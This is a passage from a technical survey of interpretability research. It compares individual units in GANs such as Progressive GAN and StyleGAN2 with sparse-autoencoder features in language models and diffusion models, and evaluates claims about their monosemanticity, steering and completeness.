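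The units also did much better on exclusivity than on completeness. The layer with the table unit had 31 units for tables or parts of tables, and the layer with the sofa unit had 65 for sofas. In the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues used a unit for parts of windows to predict whether a picture contained a large window. The prediction was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the generator often produced large windows while the unit was inactive, presumably because other units can draw windows too.

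### Removing and adding objects

A unit whose map matches trees might play no part in drawing them. Bau and colleagues therefore tested control by overwriting units while the generator ran. They ablated a set of units $U$, and they also inserted units at chosen locations by setting each one to its average value where the object is present. If $x_i$ is the picture after insertion and $x_a$ the picture after ablation, the average causal effect of the set on concept $c$ is

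$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)],$$

averaged over random codes $z$ and locations $P$. They divided this by the area that the concept normally covers so that rare objects could be compared with common ones.

Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, and trying every set of units would have taken far too long. The researchers instead gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to intervene on it. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to increase the intervention's effect on the object, with a penalty on large weights, and kept the 20 units with the highest weights.

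In conference rooms, ablating 20 of the 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs only became smaller and less dense. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, and in some scenes visually similar objects such as paintings replaced them. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training picture of that type of scene contains it. A simpler possibility is that 20 units were too few, since one layer can have 65 units for sofas. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it ablated the same number of units for every object.

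Bau and colleagues chose units in a church generator by IoU alone. Ablating the 20 units that best matched trees reduced tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had hidden them. This is good evidence of selective control, but nearly half the tree pixels did not depend on those 20 units.

Adding objects depended heavily on the surroundings. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to the same high values at different locations in church pictures. On buildings, this produced doors whose size, style and orientation suited the wall, especially where there was already a window. It almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. They traced the change through the later layers and found a larger effect when the location was on a building. A door unit therefore makes a door more likely at a location, and the other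 units there largely determine whether one appears and what it looks like.

Ablation could also remove faults. Picking out 20 units that were most active on pictures with visible artefacts took about ten minutes. Ablating them reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower values mean that generated pictures are statistically closer to real ones. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired pictures 72.4% of the time.

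Removing more artefact-causing units does not always improve an image. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) shows a picture of a church in which ablating more units shrinks a stain but degrades the trees and the church. The units that cause artefacts evidently also contribute to the rest of the image. The paper therefore reduces the selected units' activations in several layers without switching them off completely.

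### The three codes of StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2, a later GAN, gives an experimenter more places to intervene. It starts from a random vector $z$ in a space called $\mathcal{Z}$. A small network turns $z$ into a second vector $w$, in a space called $\mathcal{W}$. Each layer $\ell$ of the picture generator then computes its own style parameters from $w$:

$$s_\ell = A_\ell w + b_\ell$$

Each style parameter scales one channel of that layer. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) calls the space of these parameters StyleSpace, or $\mathcal{S}$, and its coordinates style channels. In a generator for 1024 by 1024 pixel pictures, $w$ has 512 coordinates and $\mathcal{S}$ has 9,088. Of these style channels, 6,048 scale the feature maps from which the generator builds the picture, and the other 3,040 affect the conversion to colours.

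A style channel has one value for the whole image, while a unit in a Progressive GAN has a value at each location. Style channels are not quite latent variables, because the network computes them from $z$. But since the layers have few other inputs, an experimenter can set style channels almost as if they were a latent code.

The rotation problem from VAEs also applies to $\mathcal{Z}$, since the first matrix applied to $z$ could undo any rotation. A coordinate of $w$ changes the styles of many channels. In $\mathcal{S}$, however, each coordinate scales only one channel, so the architecture gives $\mathcal{S}$ a privileged basis.

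To compare the codes, Wu and colleagues sampled 500,000 pictures of faces and labelled them with 40 classifiers for attributes such as grey hair and lipstick. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common, and used only the clearest positive and negative examples of each. They then computed DCI scores, which researchers also use for VAEs.

| Score | $\mathcal{Z}$ | $\mathcal{W}$ | $\mathcal{S}$ |
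|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

$\mathcal{S}$ scored highest on all three measures, and its advantage over $\mathcal{W}$ was largest for completeness. Part of the completeness advantage could be due to the size of $\mathcal{S}$, because the formula uses a logarithm whose base is the number of coordinates. An attribute shared equally by ten coordinates scores 0.63 in a code of 512 and 0.75 in a code of 9,088. A comparison with $\mathcal{W}+$, the 9,216-coordinate code formed by giving each layer its own $w$, largely removes this concern. On a separate set of pictures with 25 attributes, $\mathcal{W}+$ scored 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.64 for completeness, against 0.63 and 0.81 for $\mathcal{S}$.

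### Finding the style channels

One way to find useful channels is by where they change the picture. For each channel, Wu and colleagues computed how strongly each part of the picture would respond to a small change in the channel's value. They marked the most responsive area and compared it with the regions that a segmentation network had labelled, such as hair or mouth. The overlap score of channel $u$ with region $c$ is

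$$\mathrm{OC}_{u,c} = \frac{\big|(G_u > t_{u,c}) \cap M_c\big|}{|M_c|^2},$$

where $G_u$ is the map of responses, $M_c$ is the region, and the threshold makes the two areas equal in size. Squaring the denominator favours small regions, where a close match is less likely to be an accident. A channel counted as local if the same region had the highest score in most of 1,000 pictures, with the runner-up on top at most half as often.

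In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (30.9%) passed the test for a local effect, compared with 15.3% for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms. None of the colour-conversion channels had a local effect. For each region of the face, the researchers judged that between four and ten of the ten most local channels had a meaningful effect. Separate channels controlled whether the ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

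The other way starts from examples. To find a channel for grey hair, the researchers took pictures of grey-haired people and measured how far each channel's value was from its average over all pictures, in standard deviations. They then ranked the channels by

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u^e|}{\sigma_u^e},$$

where $\mu_u^e$ and $\sigma_u^e$ are the mean and standard deviation of these differences across the examples. If a channel is always about two standard deviations above average in the examples, with a spread of 0.5, it scores 4. With the same mean and a spread of 4, it would score only 0.5.

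The researchers ranked channels using 1,000 examples per attribute and inspected the top 30 for each of 26 attributes. For 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick and grey hair, they found at least one channel that cleanly controlled the attribute, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel worked. A user may need far fewer examples. For sideburns, smiling and grey hair, 20 examples were enough to put a working channel in the top five more than 92% of the time, if the search was limited to channels that affect the relevant part of the face.

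The other ten attributes, among them "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had no clean channel in this search. Some of them combine several visible changes. There were separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, but none for age as a whole. The search also missed separate channels for arched and bushy eyebrows that the first method found. The same channel ranked first for black and blond hair, so it probably tracks something closer to how light the hair is.

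*Generative Fields* (2025) measured how 4,928 style parameters changed in ten edits of pose and expression. A small set of channels dominated, which supports the earlier finding that a few channels have most of the influence. However, many of the same channels mattered in several edits, which casts doubt on how exclusive they are, since a channel that helps to change both pose and expression does not isolate either.

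### Measuring unwanted changes

To test control more fully, Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called attribute dependency. They took pictures that showed little of a target attribute $t$, such as grey hair, and changed them until the target classifier's raw output had moved by a set amount. They then recorded how far the outputs for all the other attributes had moved:

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

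Here $\Delta l_i$ is the change in the output for attribute $i$, $\sigma(l_i)$ is the usual spread of that output, and $k$ is the number of other attributes. A lower value is better. The comparison holds the change in the target attribute fixed, because a method could otherwise score well by barely changing the picture.

Single style channels were compared with two methods that change many channels together. *GANSpace* (2020) samples many codes, records the resulting activations, and finds the directions in which they vary most. A person then picks out the useful directions by looking at their effects. InterFaceGAN finds a direction in $\mathcal{W}$ from about 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples of an attribute. On gender, grey hair and lipstick, single style channels had a lower mean-AD than either method at every strength tested. The largest change in any other attribute was also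 smaller. Single channels also changed the person's identity less, as measured with a face-recognition network.

These results are strong evidence that single units can control a concept in a GAN. They are stronger in one respect than the Progressive GAN results, which came from sets of 20 units. But the comparison covered only three attributes, which Wu and colleagues chose because all three methods could change them. This excluded attributes with no clean channel, such as "young". The classifiers were also imperfect. The lipstick classifier could give a lower score to a man with lipstick than to a woman with the same amount, so the researchers measured changes in its output rather than relying on its yes-or-no answers. The measurements would also miss any side effect that none of the classifiers detect.

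Single channels also had an advantage over directions in $\mathcal{W}$ because style space has many more dimensions, which has little to do with whether concepts align with units. Moving $w$ along a direction $d$ changes the styles in every layer by $A_\ell d$. To change just one style channel, $d$ would have to leave the other 9,087 unchanged, which is generally impossible because $d$ has only 512 coordinates. The experiment compared single units in a large space with directions in a much smaller one, so it doesn't show that single units are better than directions within the same space.

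By the same argument, changing one channel normally produces a set of styles that no $z$ could have produced. Modest changes still gave realistic pictures, but the extra freedom made it harder to edit real photographs naturally. When Wu and colleagues fitted a photograph directly in $\mathcal{S}$, they got the most accurate copy but the least natural edits, while fitting it in $\mathcal{W}$ did the opposite. They therefore trained an encoder to provide a starting point in $\mathcal{S}$ and then adjusted the result only slightly.

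Researchers still use these codes to represent concepts. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains a StyleGAN and uses its codes to build a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes a classifier decide through named concepts. The paper cites StyleGAN's disentangled codes as a reason for this choice, although it uses $\mathcal{W}+$, which had scored lower than $\mathcal{S}$.

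### Why many methods look for directions

Changing one unit moves along one axis, so a search over directions includes every single unit in that space, as well as the combinations that concepts such as age seem to need. Combinations matter even more in codes whose axes have no special status. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis for Controllable Concept Manipulation*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2020) changed each of the 100 latent variables of a GAN that produces pictures of clothes and recorded how a clothing classifier's output changed. Only a few variables had a large effect on any given class, but changing five together worked better than changing the best one alone.

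It is hard to know which directions to try. A classifier can find only the concepts it was trained on, and the directions in which activations vary most may not match anything people notice. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, therefore started from human descriptions. They used BigGAN, a GAN that can generate images of a requested class, and looked for directions in $\mathcal{Z}$ that changed a given layer's activations as little as possible. Such directions tend to make a few recognisable changes, whereas a random direction changes many things at once.

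In one study, people described how 1,280 directions changed pictures of cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets. Their 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts, 1,372 of which appeared in more than one description. Many of these concepts, such as "festive", are not in any segmenter's vocabulary.

Most descriptions mentioned several changes, so the researchers had to separate them. They assumed that the direction for a description was roughly the sum of the directions for its words. If a description mentioned snow and dark clouds, for instance, its direction should be close to the sum of the directions for "snow", "dark" and "cloud". This is a linear regression:

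$$\min_E \;\lVert AE - D\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert E\rVert^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top D$$

Each row of $D$ is a direction that someone described. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if description $i$ contains word $j$ and 0 otherwise, and each row of $E$ is the resulting direction for one word. The penalty $\lambda$ stops rare words from getting very large directions.

The researchers then tested whether the directions controlled the pictures by asking new participants which of four edited pictures showed a given concept. With new pictures of the same kind of scene, people chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Among the most common words, they did best on attributes such as colour and light (79%), followed by objects (64%) and geometry (47%). When the researchers applied a direction learned from one kind of scene to another, accuracy fell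 to 39%. Some of these failures are unsurprising because the concept doesn't fit the new scene, such as kitchen appliances in a picture of a lake. Other concepts failed even though people had used the word for both kinds of scene, so their directions depended partly on the scene.

This approach finds concepts that a fixed list would miss, but it does not show that one unit isolates a concept. Each direction moves many latent variables, and the test measures only whether people can recognise the intended change, which they might do even if other things changed too. The vocabulary also depends on what the annotators happened to notice. Another option is to train the generator to have interpretable coordinates from the start. *EigenGAN* (2021) does this separately for each layer, so that the generator and its coordinates can adapt to each other during training.

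### Sparse autoencoders on GANs

There appears to be no published study of an SAE trained on the activations of an image GAN. The closest work, *Inducing Sparse Coding and And-Or Grammar from Generator Network* (2019), builds sparsity into an image generator by keeping only the $K$ largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A Top-K SAE uses the same operation, but it learns a dictionary for a host model that stays fixed, whereas this generator has to learn to work with few active units.

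The 65 sofa units in the living-room generator might be near-copies of one another, or they might track different parts and kinds of sofa. The missing experiment is to train an SAE on the same layer. The SAE might combine these units into one feature or split them further. The segmenter and interventions that Bau and colleagues used could score both the original units and the SAE features on the same pictures. Work on SAEs for image generation has concentrated on diffusion models instead, as in *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders* by Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues.

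## Sparse autoencoder features in language models

Few neurons in language models have a clear meaning, so researchers usually use SAEs to look for single-concept units. Those who propose other units tend to compare them with SAE features, so it matters how well SAE features do on the four tests. The first studies found many features that each seemed to track one concept. Later work found defects caused by the sparsity penalty itself, and also found that some popular scores were nearly the same for trained SAEs and partly random ones.

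### The first features

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and closely studied one dictionary of 4,096 features. They wanted a person to be able to describe when each feature was active, and the effects of changing a feature to match that description. In a blind rating, a human judge found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. They also argued that several features had no matching neuron.

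This left open whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million working features.

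All the texts that most strongly activate one of these features, now famous, mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also fires on images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. To check how specific such features were, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade the texts that activated them. A grade of 0 meant the feature had nothing to do with the text, and 3 meant it cleanly identified the text. This tests exclusivity, or whether a feature fires only on its concept, but it cannot reveal mentions of the bridge that the feature misses, because it covers only texts on which the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues also chose the features for this test because they were easy to interpret, and did not present them as typical.

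To steer with feature $i$, one runs the SAE on an activation $x$, replaces the feature's value $f_i(x)$ with a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes the result, and adds back the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, nearly everything cancels:

$$x' = x + \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

Steering therefore only moves the host model's activation along the feature's decoder direction $d_i$. When the bridge feature was held at a high value, Claude mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

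The formula also helps explain why a feature can detect a concept well but control it poorly, or the reverse. The encoder determines when the feature fires, the decoder determines what steering with it does, and training links the two only through the reconstruction loss.

### Are features more monosemantic than neurons?

A few striking features are weak evidence about the average one. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared whole layers, using labelled datasets for parts of speech, news topics, emotions, encyclopedia categories and named entities. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation and measured how much the lists overlapped. For parts of speech, all four lists shared about 38% of their units in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The overlap was about 18% in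 an SAE with about 16,000 features and lower still in one with 65,000.

Overlap is a crude measure, since a unit might respond weakly to one concept and strongly to another. So Fereidouni and colleagues also compared the full distributions of each unit's values. If $p_i$ is the distribution for concept $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ is entropy, the separability of the unit is

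$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

This equals 0 if the unit has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The table gives the average over all units in the layer.

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma coordinates | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
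| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

The SAEs scored higher on every dataset, but the comparison favours them in two ways. First, any unit that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, even if it is a rare feature that fires on a single news article, and larger SAEs tend to have more rare features. Second, the "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's hidden state vector, which in a transformer normally means the residual stream. That space has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are a weak baseline. Neurons that pass through a nonlinearity would have been a fairer one.

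The same researchers also tried to remove one concept without affecting the others. Their method multiplies each activation by one minus the probability that it came from the target concept. For example, if a value is three times as likely for sports articles as for all other classes combined, that probability is 0.75, and a quarter of the activation remains. They scored each method by the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. This partial suppression was more precise with SAE features than with the model's own coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons.

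When the relevant units were set to zero instead, the SAE did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. If each feature tracked one concept, switching it off completely should not have harmed the others. SAEs had an advantage only when the method accounted for how strongly a feature was firing, which suggests that many features were still shared between concepts.

### Splitting and composition

A larger dictionary has room for more concepts, but it also divides concepts that a smaller dictionary already had, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature from the one-layer model that fires on base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three features replace it, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

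To distinguish splitting from the discovery of new concepts, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. When the new feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature already there, the reconstruction usually improved, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. When the new feature was more similar to an existing one, the reconstruction tended to get worse because the SAE now represented the same thing twice. Larger SAEs contain both kinds of feature, so training a bigger one to fill the gaps also produces more fragments.

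The larger SAE sometimes merges concepts as well. Suppose a host model represents a blue square as $c + s$, where $c$ stands for blue, $s$ stands for square, and the two directions are perpendicular and have unit length. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept would activate both with value 1, giving a sparsity penalty of 2. An SAE with a single feature for blue squares, pointing along $(c+s)/\sqrt{2}$, would activate only that feature, with value $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, training a large enough SAE will therefore favour nine combined features over six simple ones.

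This lowers the score of a 1-D probe. If the three colours are equally common, the feature for blue squares fires on only a third of all squares. As a detector of squares, it has an AUC of $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$, compared with 1.0 for the simple square feature. Yet it fires only on squares, and a person looking at its top examples would find it easy to understand.

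Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE and allowed about four active entries for each. The meta-SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany, outer space and words that start with a capital E, among others. The Einstein feature may well be monosemantic, responding only to Einstein, but it is not a basic building block.

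The same team showed how this affects control of GPT-2, whose SAE has one feature for Tokyo and another for Paris. When they switched off the Tokyo feature and switched on the Paris one, the model placed Tokyo in France and also changed its language, continent and currency. By using entries of the meta-SAE instead, they could make the model change Tokyo's language to French and its currency to the euro while still placing it in Japan. They tried this on only three cities, so it is mainly an illustration.

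### Absorption

A related defect, feature absorption, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption* (2025) using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. An SAE may have a feature that seems to represent "starts with S" and activates on most such words, but not on "short". The dictionary also has a feature for the word "short", and that feature's decoder direction already includes the "starts with S" direction. Activating both features would increase the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction, so the SAE learns to activate only the "short" feature, which then represents both the word and its first letter.

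Comparing features with a linear probe trained on first letters revealed absorption. A case counts as absorption when the probe finds the letter in the activation, the main feature for that letter does not fire, and a more specific feature with a component along the probe's direction fires instead.

Absorption is a problem when a feature is used as an alarm. Checking the words that activate the "starts with S" feature would not reveal that it misses some S-words, because every word that activates it does start with S. The missed words also seem arbitrary to a human, since they depend on which words happened to get their own feature. If the feature misses a share $q$ of the S-words and never activates on words that don't start with S, its AUC is $1 - q/2$, so it would still score 0.90 if it missed a fifth of the S-words.

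### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered the concepts a host model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs that differ only in their random starting values learn substantially different features. More training data may not fix this. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

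One possible reason comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the training loss levels off early, while the decoder directions are still close to their random starting points. Suppose two SAEs learn the same concept from different starting points, and each feature's direction ends up with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its own starting point $r$. Each direction is then $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where $u$ is the concept direction that training added to both. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, are nearly perpendicular, so the two features would have a similarity of only about $0.6^2 = 0.36$. A comparison that required 0.7 would count them as different features, although both had picked up the same concept.

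Disagreement between seeds means that a single feature's direction can depend heavily on chance, though it does not prove that the concepts differ. A claim about "the" feature for a concept should therefore still hold after the SAE is retrained. VAEs had the same problem with random seeds, and their reconstruction error did not reveal it either.

### SAE probes against simple baselines

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help with tasks that people care about. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, which Luo and colleagues later used for their 1-D probes, and compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes trained on the host model's activations.

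The researchers tested SAE probes in conditions where they should have an advantage: few training examples, very unequal classes, partly wrong labels, and training data that differed from the test data. In each case, an ordinary probe can learn a pattern that holds only in the training set, and a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to do so. SAE probes did better on some datasets. But when the researchers chose the best probe for each task, adding SAE probes to the candidates did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well.

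These results are stronger evidence against the completeness of SAE features than against their exclusivity. An ordinary probe uses labels to fit a direction to the task, while an SAE feature is fixed before anyone chooses the task. A "baseball" feature that doesn't fire on some baseball players will perform worse than the probe, even if it never fires on anything else.

### Steering and AxBench

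AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and others introduced in 2025, tests detection and steering. SAEs did worse at detection than simple methods such as taking the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. They also did worse than several baselines at steering, where prompting the model to mention the concept worked best.

In the steering test, a model answers ordinary instructions while the researcher pushes it towards a concept. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three:

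$$\text{rating} = \frac{3}{1/g_{\text{fluency}} + 1/g_{\text{instruction}} + 1/g_{\text{concept}}}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a rating of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the rating 0. A feature therefore gets a rating of 0 if it makes every answer about baseball but ruins the grammar, or if it leaves the answer fluent but without baseball.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor labels. Its features came with descriptions that a language model had written after looking at activating texts. If the description is wrong, steering can work and still fail the test. They instead matched features to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature and tag, they asked how well the feature's firing predicted the tag, using a calibrated F1 score:

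$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{2\,\mathrm{TPR} + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR}}$$

Here TPR is the share of tagged posts on which the feature fires, FNR is the share it misses, FPR is the share of other posts on which it fires, and $\pi_0$ is an assumed frequency for the tag. They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which makes the score very sensitive to false positives. A feature that fires on every baseball post and on 1% of other posts has an $F_1$ of only 0.17, although its AUC is 0.995.

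Steering Gemma 2 9B with the 50 best matches from each site did nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, and equaled it on several sites. Prompting did better overall, but only slightly better on the concept grade alone. Features that passed the matching test also steered well when Jørgensen and Hansen left out a filter that had checked each feature's effect on the output. In this sample, then, a feature's ability to detect a concept was a fairly good guide to its ability to steer the output. This is in some tension with Mueller and colleagues' finding that the two often diverge.

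The difference probably comes from selection. Jørgensen and Hansen looked at the best 50 pairs of features and popular tags and tuned the steering strength for each pair, while AxBench used one setting for all features. Their result shows that an SAE contains some features that both detect and control a concept, but not that a typical feature does or that every concept has such a feature. They describe steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, useful mainly in research for confirming what a feature means.

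### Tests against random features

A probing score can look good just because there are many features to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with some parts left random. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at random values. Another did the same with the encoder directions, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. A third, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, could adjust the decoder directions but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Each SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features.

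SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark that combines several measures of SAE quality, includes a probing test. The test finds the single feature that best separates positive from negative examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures how accurately that feature predicts the concept. At one level of sparsity, a fully trained SAE and an SAE with random decoder directions both scored 0.70, while one with random encoder directions scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50.

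The trained features score only slightly higher than the random ones, and their score is itself low. If the best of 73,728 features is right only 70% of the time, then for many of these concepts no single feature is a good detector. A result of this size also proves little, because picking the best candidate from a random encoder was almost enough to match a trained SAE. Among that many random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given concept direction will typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09.

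Automatic interpretability ratings had a similar problem. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most, and used the description to guess which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. The guesses were right 90% of the time for fully trained features and 88% for soft-frozen ones.

The experiments measured control with RAVEL, a test of factual edits. It copies selected feature values from one city to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris, and checks whether the model's answers now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at most sparsity levels. The soft-frozen version reached 0.78, while the versions with a random decoder or encoder scored around 0.6. RAVEL may copy many features at once, so a high score does not require any single feature to isolate a concept.

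The soft-frozen SAE supplies the most striking results, but it is less random than it sounds. Its directions have plenty of room to learn, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with a truly random component did clearly worse on factual edits and on reconstruction, where they explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE. SAE researchers should find the probing result hardest to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

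Their other experiment is more troubling for SAEs themselves. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all among the most common. The fourth, a Top-K SAE, recovered 43%.

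The experiment's setting is hard because the active concepts interfere strongly with one another. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference on any one reading is about $\sqrt{19}/10 \approx 0.44$ of a typical concept's strength. With 160 active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26. Still, the experiment shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well while missing most of the concepts, and that it misses rare concepts first.

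### Better architectures and the case for discovery

SAE researchers have responded to these defects mostly with new designs. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, below which the feature stays at zero. BatchTopK, which Leask and colleagues introduced, fixes the total number of active features per batch but lets the number vary between inputs, so more features can be active on a complicated sentence. Matryoshka SAEs train a small dictionary nested inside larger ones. The small dictionary has to reconstruct the input by itself, so training favors general features that keep firing even when a more specific feature is available.

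It is hard to tell how much these designs have helped. JumpReLU and BatchTopK are among the best performers on SAEBench, but in the artificial test they recovered far fewer true directions than the older Top-K design. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, Top-K found 99.9% of them and BatchTopK found 3. Ranking designs by the usual benchmarks could therefore nearly reverse their ranking by concept recovery, at least on data like these.

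Supporters also object that most of the baselines work only for concepts chosen in advance. Anyone with labelled examples of baseball can train a probe on them and has little need for an SAE. An SAE is meant to find concepts that nobody thought to label. For example, Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to insecure code and to abstract discussion of security flaws. The 113 tasks and AxBench both start from a list of concepts, so neither tests this use.

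The argument is good, but discovery also relies most heavily on the weakest evidence. Without labels, researchers must judge a feature by its activating texts or an automatic description, and these look almost as convincing for soft-frozen features. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that steering offers a partial check, because a label that came from a quirk of the dataset is unlikely to predict how the feature affects the model's output. A missing feature is harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that even their dictionaries are incomplete, so failing to find a feature for deception, for example, would not be evidence that the model lacks the concept.

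## Sparse autoencoder features in image diffusion models

Several groups have trained SAEs on the denoising networks of image diffusion models, so SAE features can be compared with individual neurons in the same generative model.

### What the model computes and where SAEs attach

A text-to-image diffusion model has three main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors $c$. A denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. In training, the denoiser receives a compressed picture $x_t$ that contains noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$, and it learns to estimate that noise by minimising

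$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2.$$

At each denoising step, the model estimates the noise and removes part of it. Older versions of Stable Diffusion typically need tens of steps, according to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026). SDXL Turbo, a faster version of the later model SDXL, needs one to four.

The denoiser in these models is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture to a coarse grid, processes it at the narrowest point (the bottleneck), and enlarges it again. Transformer blocks along the way bring in the prompt. Some newer models, such as FLUX.1, use a transformer throughout. Researchers can train an SAE on activations from any of these places or from the text encoder. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, note that SAEs on the text encoder have given good control over pictures. But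 such an SAE changes the instructions the denoiser receives, so it is less likely to reveal the concepts the denoiser itself uses.

### Features in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained a separate SAE for each of four transformer blocks in SDXL Turbo. They chose these four of the 11 blocks because disabling them changed the images most. Each block adds an update to the residual stream at every point of a 16 by 16 grid. Single-step generation from 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million of these updates per block for training, each with 1,280 numbers. Each SAE had 5,120 features, and the best SAEs kept 160 active at each point.

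One SAE serves the whole grid, so each feature produces a map over the picture, much as a GAN channel does. An experimenter can therefore steer part of a picture by adding the feature's direction $d$ to the update $\Delta_{ij}$ at chosen grid points:

$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + A_{ij}\, d$$

The values $A_{ij}$ set where the feature acts and how strongly. In one example, the researchers gave a pirate's face the texture of a tiger's coat.

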